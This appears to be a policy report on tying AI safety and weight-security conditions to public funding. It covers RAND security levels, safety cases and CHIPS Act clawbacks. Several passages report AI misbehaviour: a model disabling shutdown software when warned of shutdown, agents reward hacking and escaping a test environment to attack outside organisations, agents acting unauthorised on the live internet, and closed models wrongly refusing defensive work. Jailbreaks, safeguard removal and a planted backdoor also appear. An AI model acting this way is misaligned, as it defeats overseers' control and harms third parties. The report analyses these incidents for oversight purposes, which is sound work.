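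Some of CAISI's other reports compare only ability, which determines how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. In late 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, solved 40 percent of the hacking exercises in one benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. In spring 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, though the lag looked more like two months on benchmarks DeepSeek had picked itself. DeepSeek had an interest in looking strong, but a grant recipient whose security obligations rise with its model's ability would have an interest in looking weak. A ministry therefore shouldn't rely on a company's own measurements in either case.

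*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Moonshot's newer model by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models ran with their outer filters switched off, so the results cannot be used to compare safeguards.

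Tests from outside government suggest that newcomers' models differ greatly in how well they withstand jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports results from Holistic AI, a commercial vendor. MiniMax M2, from a young Chinese company, withstood every jailbreak attempt, as did Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek's model withstood 87 percent and Moonshot's Kimi K2 only 42 percent. A small model from Alibaba, the oldest and richest of the Chinese companies in the test, had the lowest result, 32 percent. DeepSeek's 87 percent looks very different from CAISI's finding, but the two testers used different DeepSeek models and attacks.

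In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that describes itself as independent, published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several of them. But in 39 percent of tests, after a warning that shutdown was near, it disabled the software meant to shut it down. The rate fell to 2 percent when the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

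None of these laboratories tested how well a company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute does not grade this either, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. Neither a model's resistance to jailbreaks nor a company's grade shows how well the weights are guarded. A ministry therefore can't use public gradings to place a start-up on RAND's scale of security levels, and if it were worried about theft, it would have to inspect the start-up itself.

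### Accidents at the leading laboratories

Developers with good safety grades still had serious accidents in 2026. The analyst Alex Colville recounts in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed security incidents caused by their AI agents. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause, meaning that the agents looked for ways to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Australia's government has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

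Government testers had a similar accident. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its cyber-misuse filters, took the other 2. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

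The leaders' models are the best at hacking, so an escape by one of them can do more damage than an escape by a weaker one. The greatest risk of this kind of accident may therefore come from a company near the top of the index. The UK case also raises a problem with the popular condition that a start-up test its model for hacking ability. If a ministry requires the test and the start-up runs it on a poorly isolated system, the condition may cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. It would be safer to pay for the test at a laboratory that can contain it, although even UK AISI did not manage that every time.

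Fewer accidents have come to light at new developers than at established ones, but this doesn't show that fewer have happened. Colville looked at technical papers from Chinese laboratories and found agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None reported a break-out from a properly secured environment or an attack on an outsider, but neither Chinese nor American law requires a company to tell the public about such an incident.

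### Resources, priorities and disclosure

A new developer may do worse on safety and security because it has less money and staff, because it cares less about safety, or because it publishes less about what it does. A condition on public support would work differently in each case.

Lack of money explains less of the gap between these nine companies than one might expect. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet its model withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. xAI is much better funded but scored lower on the index, and Alibaba Cloud is wealthier than Z.ai but did no better. Resources probably matter more for a company with thirty employees, especially for security, and a ministry that sets conditions for such a company would also have to supply the resources to meet them.

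Developers' priorities seem to explain more. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Requiring one named person to approve each release would cost almost nothing, so not having such a rule is mainly a choice. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F in about half a year. Established companies' priorities can slip too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when their models approach dangerous limits.

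A condition can change a recipient's priorities directly by making the next payment depend on a test or approval that the company would otherwise skip. Some indirect evidence suggests that companies respond to specific duties. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, praised several practices of Chinese companies that domestic rules had encouraged. Those rules include binding requirements to label AI content and report incidents. But they do not tie duties to how capable a model is, according to findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The companies apparently do little more than the rules specify, which is a reason to name the required tests in the contract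 instead of asking for "responsible development". Other differences between the countries could also explain the pattern.

Differences in disclosure widen the apparent gap, though nobody knows by how much. SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases from nine Chinese companies and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had a result available by launch. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm warned against using the figures to rank companies because they name versions and sizes in different ways. SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result towards its other sizes and versions, so a company that releases many variants can look worse. The sample also includes established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figures.

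Some of the missing results exist but are not public. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a Chinese research institute that tests models with an industry alliance, has found high risks in some models but reports most results without naming the model. Companies also don't always control what they may publish. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

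Disclosure is the easiest of the three to change with a funding condition, since a ministry can ask for test results in confidence and withhold payment until it gets them. The ministry would then know whether a start-up with a poor public record had done the tests. Disclosure would not make the model harder to steal or misuse unless the ministry also required the start-up to fix the problems the tests found.

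## What safety and security standards would require of a recipient

An enforceable condition has to state what the recipient must do or hand over, and by when. A ministry that asks a start-up for "industry-standard security" is being too vague. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of security standards in their safety frameworks. It lists six, from government control catalogues to commercial audits.

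### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out a scale of security levels for this purpose, each matched to a class of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it blocks, and adjusted the lists of defences after more advice from the experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

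| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Login with a second factor, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
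| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A start-up that rents chips from a large cloud provider gets some of the SL1 protections automatically. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied everywhere, but it does not cover theft by insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. A ministry concerned about employees stealing the model would therefore need to require SL3. Under SL3, researchers can still run and experiment with the model, but only through an interface that makes the model file hard to copy.

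The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because the files are large. Copying one terabyte over a link that carries a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. If the hardware lets only a megabyte per second through, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice the theft. Some of RAND's experts found these limits extremely useful, while others found them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

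The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but their disagreements grew with each level. At the highest levels, some believed the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A contract that specifies only "SL3" would therefore leave the two sides to argue over what that means. The ministry could instead attach a list of measures and cite established standards where they exist. RAND's SL3 list, for instance, includes NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers.

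*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards institute, work with CAISI on voluntary security standards for frontier developers. The standards would cover access controls, monitoring for insider threats, records of where training data came from, and checks that nobody has altered a model in use. They would be voluntary for the industry but binding on any recipient whose contract cited them.

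Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect everything a thief might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to the methods behind a model, which are held in source code, documents and people's memories. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. If a start-up's main asset is a cheaper way to train models, a clause that mentions only weights leaves that asset unprotected.

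### The levels developers have reached

Laboratories do not publish their current security levels, according to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, which the research organisation FAR.AI hosts on its website. The speaker adds that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. A laboratory that allows this does not meet SL2, whatever other protections it has.

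Published plans were modest too. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, as Nevo complains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In its own framework, OpenAI promised no concrete security measures for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo co-wrote the RAND scale and wants the US government to pay for better security, so he has reason to stress the gaps, but anyone can check the frameworks, which are public. A ministry that required SL3 would have asked more of a start-up than Google DeepMind had promised for a dangerous model.

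RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports of leaked models from Meta and from Mistral, which was founded the year before its model leaked.

RAND judged that SL5 was impossible in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, a developer would train and study its models on a network with no outside connections. The model weights would be kept in enclaves inside that network. Each enclave would be in a single building and have a physical limit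 on how much data can leave it.

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings, staff vetting and chips with built-in protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of their security, and a start-up cannot make Nvidia redesign them. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A start-up acting alone therefore could not meet a contract that required SL5.

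Below SL5, the ministry's main concern is timing. A start-up that will need SL4 in three years has to choose its building and chips long before then. RAND advises organisations that must climb several levels quickly to start the slow measures while they are still working on the easier ones. The ministry could therefore ask for a security plan with dates when it signs the contract.

### Documents and reports the recipient owes

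The recipient should hand over more than a score for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest a report with the methods, the results and the script that ran the test, so that someone else could repeat it. The report would naturally go to a government testing body such as CAISI or UK AISI, whether or not that body ran the test. The recipient could give the public a shorter version that leaves out anything useful to an attacker. The contract also needs to set a deadline well before release, so that the report can still affect the release decision.

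A recipient submits its safety framework to the ministry and also publishes it. The framework covers the whole company, so the recipient writes it once and updates it. According to Buhl and colleagues, existing frameworks describe thresholds, safeguards and how the company will measure dangerous capabilities. A start-up can copy most of this from a larger company, but a ministry should be wary if the start-up hasn't adapted the framework to its own models.

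A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, an independent reviewer examines it, and whoever decides on release receives both the case and the review. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a large model that anyone with a free account can use online:

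- The scope describes the model, who can use it and which safeguards are in place.
- The objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- The argument is that the model cannot do enough damage even if it tries, because it stays below a set of capability limits.
- The evidence includes test reports, the advice of experts who helped choose the limits and a report from outsiders who attacked the system.

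A company can follow its own safety framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model if it set the thresholds in the wrong place. In a safety case, the company must also justify those thresholds. Safety cases spread in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics blamed the old rules for letting companies meet design requirements without thinking about the whole system. Critics of safety cases say a polished argument can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

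OpenAI has introduced safety cases. It has also tightened its checks since a hacking accident in July 2026, and a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. A ministry that funded a developer with the same system would not see the safety cases or reviews unless its contract entitled it to copies.

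Recipients report incidents to the ministry or a body it names. Under the strictest scheme Mitch and colleagues outline, developers report incidents as they happen and send a risk report every quarter. The contract should define an incident, since a start-up under pressure will read a vague term narrowly. The definition could include any attempt to steal weights, any copy found outside the permitted servers, and any AI agent that acts outside its test environment. UK AISI's accident with agents on the live internet would count even if it had harmed nobody. A short notice within days, followed by a full account of the cause, would be more useful than one late report.

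Whistleblower protection lets the recipient's employees, rather than the recipient itself, take concerns to the ministry or another public body. The recipient promises not to punish them or forbid them to speak. This promise can conflict with the security terms. The draft SL5 standard calls for confidentiality agreements and restrictions on former employees, which get stricter as people gain access to more sensitive material. A contract with such terms should state plainly that they do not prevent anyone from reporting a danger to the government.

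### Running a test or staying below a risk level

Most of these duties are process requirements, which oblige the recipient to run a test, write a document or keep a log. An outcome requirement sets a result the recipient must achieve, such as keeping the risk of a disaster below a certain level. The certification scheme that Jensen and colleagues modelled uses this second kind of requirement.

Outcome requirements have worked well across different sites. US rules for chemical plants set 18 security objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each plant decide how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. If the rules required a fence, the university would have to enclose an open campus, although locks and access controls on that building would protect the chemicals better. They also found that detailed rules can lead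 companies to complete a checklist and assume that this makes them secure.

An AI developer would find it hard to prove that it meets a target such as the yearly disaster probability of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. If a system runs for N years without a disaster, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly probability is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. The developer has to argue from indirect evidence instead, such as capability tests, and nobody knows how to measure the link between test scores and real disasters.

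Smaller outcomes are easier to measure, but a small test still leaves considerable uncertainty. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. Even if a model refused all 30, it could, by the same statistics, still comply with up to about 9.5 percent of similar requests. Lowering that limit below 1 percent would require about 300 requests, all refused, and attackers could still try requests unlike any in the test.

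The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) requires developers to hold new training data in an isolated area, screen it for poisoning with software and human reviewers, and invest in better detection. Here too, the standard cannot require developers to catch all poisoned data, because no known method does so reliably.

Process requirements also suit small companies. When a rule sets only the goal, each company must assess its own risks and defend its plan to a reviewer. Smaller American health care providers, for example, struggled to complete the risk assessments that privacy law required. A start-up with thirty employees would probably find a list of tests and security measures easier to follow.

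But a start-up can run every required test, get alarming results and release the model anyway. The ministry can prevent this by requiring a decision rule before testing. For instance, the recipient might agree not to release a model that scores above a set threshold on a biology test until an independent reviewer has accepted a safety case. Such a rule attaches a definite consequence to a bad result without requiring anyone to calculate the probability of a disaster.

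### Duties that grow with the developer

Demanding SL4 from a start-up whose model is years behind the frontier would be wasteful, but SL2 would be recklessly low once the start-up had caught up. The chemical plant rules deal with this problem by covering only sites that hold more than certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. For an AI developer, the threshold could be based on the computing power used for training or the model's measured capability.

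The table shows how a start-up's duties could rise as it grows, starting from the British fund's maximum award of one million GPU hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that award provides about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues assumes a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which would take the start-up about 70 million GPU hours. The table's thresholds are only illustrative, and its practice attack is the 32-step network attack that CAISI and UK AISI used to test Kimi K3.

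| | Early | Growing | Near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours for the largest model | 1 million | 10 million | 70 million |
| Or this measured capability | – | Gets halfway through the practice attack on average | Usually finishes the practice attack |
| Weight security | SL2 | SL3 | SL4, with a plan for SL5 |
| Before release | Capability test report | Test report and safety case | Test report and safety case, due before internal use |
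| Other duties | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Quarterly risk reports as well | Safety review at each stage of development as well |

The ministry knows in advance how many GPU hours the start-up will use, particularly if it supplies them, so computing power is a good trigger for security measures, which have to be ready before there are any weights to steal. Computing power is a poor measure of danger when the start-up adapts someone else's model, as many government-backed projects do, because the start-up's own training run accounts for only part of what the finished model can do. The ministry could also count the computing power used by the original developer, if it can find the figure.

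Measured capability tracks the danger more closely, but it can be measured only once the model exists. A start-up whose model unexpectedly passes the hacking threshold cannot build SL3 protection in a few days. Capability is therefore better suited to deciding what the start-up must do before release, and the contract should also specify where the weights will be kept while protection is built if the model turns out more capable than planned. The tests also need repeating. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training, and must write a new safety case once progress has used up that margin.

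Any threshold gives a company a reason to stop just short of it. Kimi K3 got just past halfway on average, and a slightly weaker model would not have triggered the duties in the middle column. More stages with smaller steps would reduce that incentive but add paperwork.

A shared national scale would spare each ministry from inventing its own stages. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and several security agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. It would give them six months to publish the scale, which looks optimistic given how much RAND's experts disagreed about the higher security levels.

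### When the recipient must publish its weights

A ministry that wants its money to benefit everyone may ask the recipient to publish the finished model. If the same contract also requires SL3, the two terms conflict because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies of a public model has no value. The security clause still matters for models the recipient does not publish, and before release, when a thief could get the model before anyone has tested it.

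Most of the burden then falls on testing before release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes a study in which her team removed the safeguards from several open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost". Some researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, but Guerra says it is unclear whether they will succeed. Testers should therefore remove an open-weight model's refusals before measuring what it can do. Guerra also cautions that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, so a worrying result does not prove that the model would enable one.

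The safety case also gets harder to write. The developer of a closed model can argue that the model is too weak to cause a disaster or that its safeguards will hold. In practice, a developer that publishes the weights can use only the first argument. A one-year margin for better tools is also too short for a model that nobody can recall, because people may still be improving it five years later.

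A developer that publishes its model's weights still has some security duties. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a paper by Microsoft and Nvidia, which warns that others may alter a model before it reaches the people who run it. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery needed only a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a flaw in a small Alibaba model that made it reveal login details when it received a certain trigger. A recipient could cryptographically sign its files so that users can check that they have the originals. Signing costs little, and requiring it of an open-weight project is more useful than requiring SL3.

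There are good reasons to publish weights despite these risks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help defenders and let outsiders find flaws. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and refused to help. Some of the signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run a free model.

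A ministry can choose an option between full publication and secrecy. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, explains that a developer can release weights, code, training data and documentation separately. A start-up could publish its code and data but withhold the weights, or publish its smaller models and withhold the largest. The contract could also make the duty to publish depend on test results. The start-up would publish the model if it stayed below the agreed thresholds with its safeguards removed. Otherwise, the duty would lapse and the start-up would keep the weights at the security level for its stage.

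## How conditions are written into grants, compute awards and investments

After a ministry decides which security measures and tests to require, it has to write them into a contract that specifies when the recipient must comply, who can change the terms and what the ministry may do if the recipient breaches them. Governments have much more experience writing such contracts in housing, energy and manufacturing than in AI.

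### Four choices behind every condition

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) compares ten programmes in which a state supported private firms and asked for something in return. It counts a requirement as a condition only if firms would normally regard meeting it as a cost. If a government pays exporters and exports rise, the firms have only responded to the payment, but a requirement that they also train workers is a condition. By this definition, requiring a start-up to guard its model's weights is a condition of a compute award, but requiring it to train the model is not.

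Their taxonomy sorts conditions along four dimensions:

- The behaviour the state wants to change. It may want affordable access to the product, work towards a public goal, a share of the profits, or reinvestment of the profits in research or training. Most safety conditions belong with the public goals.
- How fixed the terms are. Every recipient may face the same rules, or each may negotiate its own and revise them later.
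- How the two sides share risk and reward. This includes who bears the loss if the project fails and whether the state gains if it succeeds.
- How the state measures and monitors performance. Some programmes have numerical targets and inspections, while others have only general aims.

The German public bank KfW ran a programme that seems to have worked. It lent money for energy-efficient buildings at 0.75 percent interest, when the long-term rate was 2.68 percent. Once an expert had certified the finished building, KfW cancelled part of the debt, with larger reductions for more efficient buildings. In 2020, it cancelled 40 percent of the loan for owners who renovated to the highest standard. KfW lent about €100 billion in all. One evaluation estimated that the buildings financed in a single year saved about 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. Mazzucato and Rodrik do not estimate how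 much of this saving the loans caused, and some owners would presumably have insulated their buildings anyway.

KfW's borrowers had to prove that they had met the standard. Owners who didn't prove it owed the whole loan, so the bank did not have to discover a breach and then fight for its money. A ministry could copy this by recording a compute award as a debt and cancelling it when independent reviewers were satisfied. Insulation stays in the wall after an inspection, but a start-up can relax its security the next day, so the ministry should probably cancel the debt in stages.

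Italy had less success with Law 488/92, which put nearly €26 billion into about 77,000 investment projects between 1996 and 2007, mostly in the south. The ministry ranked applicants partly on the jobs they promised and how small a subsidy they requested. It paid in instalments and checked whether firms met their targets. But an early evaluation by Bronzini and de Blasio found that the rise in investment did not last, perhaps because firms had only brought forward projects they already planned. Later studies were more favourable. Cingano and colleagues found more investment and employment over six years. They also found that giving politicians less say in the ranking could have cut costs substantially.

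A start-up could likewise promise a security upgrade that it had already budgeted for. This matters less for a safety condition than for a jobs subsidy, because the contract still stops the start-up from dropping the upgrade when money runs short.

In the best-known precedent, South Korea and Taiwan tied cheap credit and tax breaks to explicit export targets in the 1960s. Schmitz argues in *Industrial Policy Conditionality* that such targets suit firms catching up with known technology. Where the technology is still uncertain, he recommends milestones, repayable advances and evaluation afterwards. An AI contract would need both kinds of term, because a ministry can specify on the first day where a start-up may store its model weights but may have to revise the list of dangerous capabilities as models improve.

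Mazzucato and Rodrik describe other programmes with clauses worth borrowing. Britain's Regional Selective Assistance, which paid firms to create jobs in poorer areas, made a first payment just large enough to start the project and released the rest as the firm met its targets. In Scotland's auction of seabed for wind farms, each bidder wrote its own plan for spending on suppliers. The plan became part of the contract, and the bidder needed the landlord's consent to depart far from it. A bidder that spent less than a quarter of what it had promised would not get its final lease.

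An AI developer's safety framework could become binding in the same way. The ministry would attach the version in force at signing, and the developer could no longer weaken it on its own, as several leading companies have done with their promises to pause. But applicants who write their own promises have a reason to promise little, so the ministry would also need to set a minimum standard.

When the state takes equity in a developer, the contract should say that safety conditions still apply after the state sells its shares. Israel's state venture fund, Yozma, let companies buy out its stake within seven years. With a similar option, a successful start-up could end any condition that depends on the state being a shareholder, just as its model becomes dangerous.

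### The CHIPS Act guardrails

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies make computer chips in the United States. Congress did not want recipients to also expand chip production in rival countries such as China, so it added restrictions known as guardrails. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the final rule on these restrictions, is detailed enough to serve as a contract template. Each recipient must sign an agreement by the day of the award. The agreement lists the recipient's existing factories in "countries of concern" and their production capacity, which gives both sides a baseline.

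For ten years from the award, the Expansion Clawback bars the recipient from making a significant deal that materially expands its chip production in a country of concern. An expansion is material if new cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space raise a factory's capacity more than 5 percent above the level recorded in the agreement. If the factory makes older chips, such as processors of the 28-nanometre generation or earlier, the owner may add space that raises capacity by just under 10 percent. The owner may go beyond that only if at least 85 percent of the factory's output, by value, ends up in products used in a country of concern.

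For the term of the award, the Technology Clawback forbids the recipient from knowingly doing joint research on sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern" or licensing such technology to one. This category includes companies based in China and companies on any of several US sanctions lists. A recipient also counts as acting knowingly if it deliberately avoids finding out who its partner is. Research that began before the government declared the technology sensitive may continue if the agreement lists that research.

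A recipient must notify the Secretary of Commerce of any planned deal that might expand capacity in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. The Secretary then has 90 days to reach an initial decision, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The recipient has 14 days to request reconsideration, and the Secretary has 60 days to respond. The Secretary can also open a review without a notice, for example after a tip from a competitor.

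If the Secretary confirms a breach, the recipient can owe the full award plus interest. The government may also suspend payments after the initial decision. For a prohibited expansion, the Secretary may instead waive some or all of the repayment and negotiate a mitigation agreement, which sets terms to reduce the risk to national security. A recipient that breaks those terms can again owe the full sum. The Technology Clawback does not allow this alternative for the recipient's own breaches, because the Act orders the government to recover the whole award.

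### What changed between the proposed and the final rule

NIST published a proposed rule in March 2023 and received 27 sets of comments. Chipmakers objected that routine equipment upgrades could count as a material expansion. NIST agreed to count only added physical space, partly because space fluctuates less than output and is much easier to monitor. NIST also dropped a proposal to treat any deal above $100,000 as significant and left the threshold to be set in each agreement.

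The largest dispute was over related companies. The proposed rule covered a recipient's affiliates and set the threshold for affiliation at 50 percent of voting rights. Commenters pointed out that the Act uses roughly 80 percent ownership for the Expansion Clawback and does not mention affiliates in the Technology Clawback. NIST therefore removed its definition of affiliates. The Expansion Clawback now covers the recipient and its group, as defined in the Act, and the Technology Clawback covers only the recipient.

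That left a gap, because a parent company could have one subsidiary accept the grant while another licensed the forbidden technology. NIST closed it with a separate contract term, which lets the government recover up to the full award if any company under common control does what the recipient may not. Under this term, the government can choose a milder remedy, such as a mitigation agreement. The final rule's automatic penalty therefore covers fewer companies than its discretionary one, which gives large groups some flexibility without letting them avoid the condition by moving work between subsidiaries.

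### Adapting the guardrails to AI

NIST expected its rule to be cheap to enforce because it assumed at most ten notices a year, which would cost about $110,000 to review, and thought a new chip factory would probably be noticed. An AI start-up, by contrast, can copy its model weights to an unapproved server in an afternoon without outsiders noticing.

A requirement for "adequate weight security" is therefore much harder to apply than a 5 percent limit on factory space. The ministry can do what NIST did and choose terms an inspector can count. The contract could specify which servers may hold the weights, how many people may have access, how fast data may leave, and how many days the start-up has to install urgent software updates. Meeting these terms doesn't guarantee security, since a thief may get in through a weakness nobody listed. But the start-up would know what to do, and a breach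 of contract would be easier to prove.

Recovering an award also does less for the public when the recipient is an AI developer rather than a chipmaker. NIST reasoned that a chipmaker would keep running its American factories even after repaying its award, because they cost so much to build and already had customers. The public would still have most of what it wanted. If a start-up releases a dangerous model and then repays its award, nobody can undo the model's training or retrieve the copies.

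Repayment may not even deter the start-up. A million GPU hours are worth £2 million at an assumed price of £2 each, and a company whose investors will put in £50 million once the model is released could treat repaying that as a modest fee. An AI contract therefore has to rely more on advance notice and approval. The recipient should have to wait for the ministry's answer before it starts a large training run, moves the weights or releases the model. Ninety days would be too long for a small company with idle chips, so the ministry would have to answer within a few weeks.

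Other parts of the rule need smaller changes:

- The "knowingly" test works for technology licensing, which a company does on purpose. Weights are more likely to leak through carelessness, so a security duty should apply whether or not the recipient knew about the weakness.
- The term on related companies should cover anyone who receives the weights from the recipient, including a sister company or a buyer.
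- The baseline should list the start-up's existing models, research partners and security measures, as the CHIPS agreements list factories and continuing research.
- A mitigation agreement makes sense for a weakness the start-up can still repair. It is of little use after the weights have leaked.

### Proposals to tie AI support to safety

In 2025, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed the *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, companies would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish their findings with sensitive parts removed, and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a kind of safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

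If a company raises its qualifying spending from $10 million to $14 million, it saves $1 million in tax under a credit that covers only the increase, and $3.5 million under one that covers all the spending. It is unclear which version the proposal would create, although the second would cost far more and mostly reward work the company was already doing. The company would also have to raise its spending every year to keep qualifying, which gives it a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. ARI's eight categories, which include fairness and collaboration between humans and AI, are broad enough to make relabeling easy.

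The proposal requires a company to have a safety policy but does not provide for outside checks on whether the company follows it. Like other tax relief, the credit would do little for a loss-making start-up unless the government paid it out in cash.

AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes much tougher enforcement. The institute, a US research group, wants every form of federal help for data centres to carry automatic clawbacks proportional to the breach. The government would verify compliance rather than rely on companies' declarations, for example by checking job claims against wage records and energy claims against audited bills. Repeat offenders would lose their support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more.

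These conditions cover energy, water, jobs, taxes and executive pay, but not stolen weights or dangerous models. The AI Now Institute also opposes using them to justify new subsidies. A ministry could still reuse the enforcement terms. For instance, a cloud provider's logs could serve the same purpose as the wage records. The institute praises the Technology Clawback as a strong example, but says many other CHIPS conditions were not legally binding and that the government rolled them back during implementation.

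AI Now would also apply limits to the parent company and add up the support that all its subsidiaries receive. This would stop a developer from splitting one large award into several small ones with lighter duties, but not from keeping its whole project just below a threshold. Schmitz reports that firms in a European Union subsidy programme have done this to avoid the clawback rules that would apply at €50 million.

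Automatic clawbacks are a poor fit for some AI safety duties. An unpaid energy bill is a definite amount, so the government can recover the same sum. No fraction of an award obviously corresponds to an unlocked server, so the contract would have to set the amounts in advance.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes attaching conditions to chips instead of money. Governments would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced AI chips only if the companies accepted oversight. Companies would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety test results. Later, they might also need regulators' approval before a run. Belfield would apply the same approach to countries through a Secure Chips Agreement,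 which would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI.

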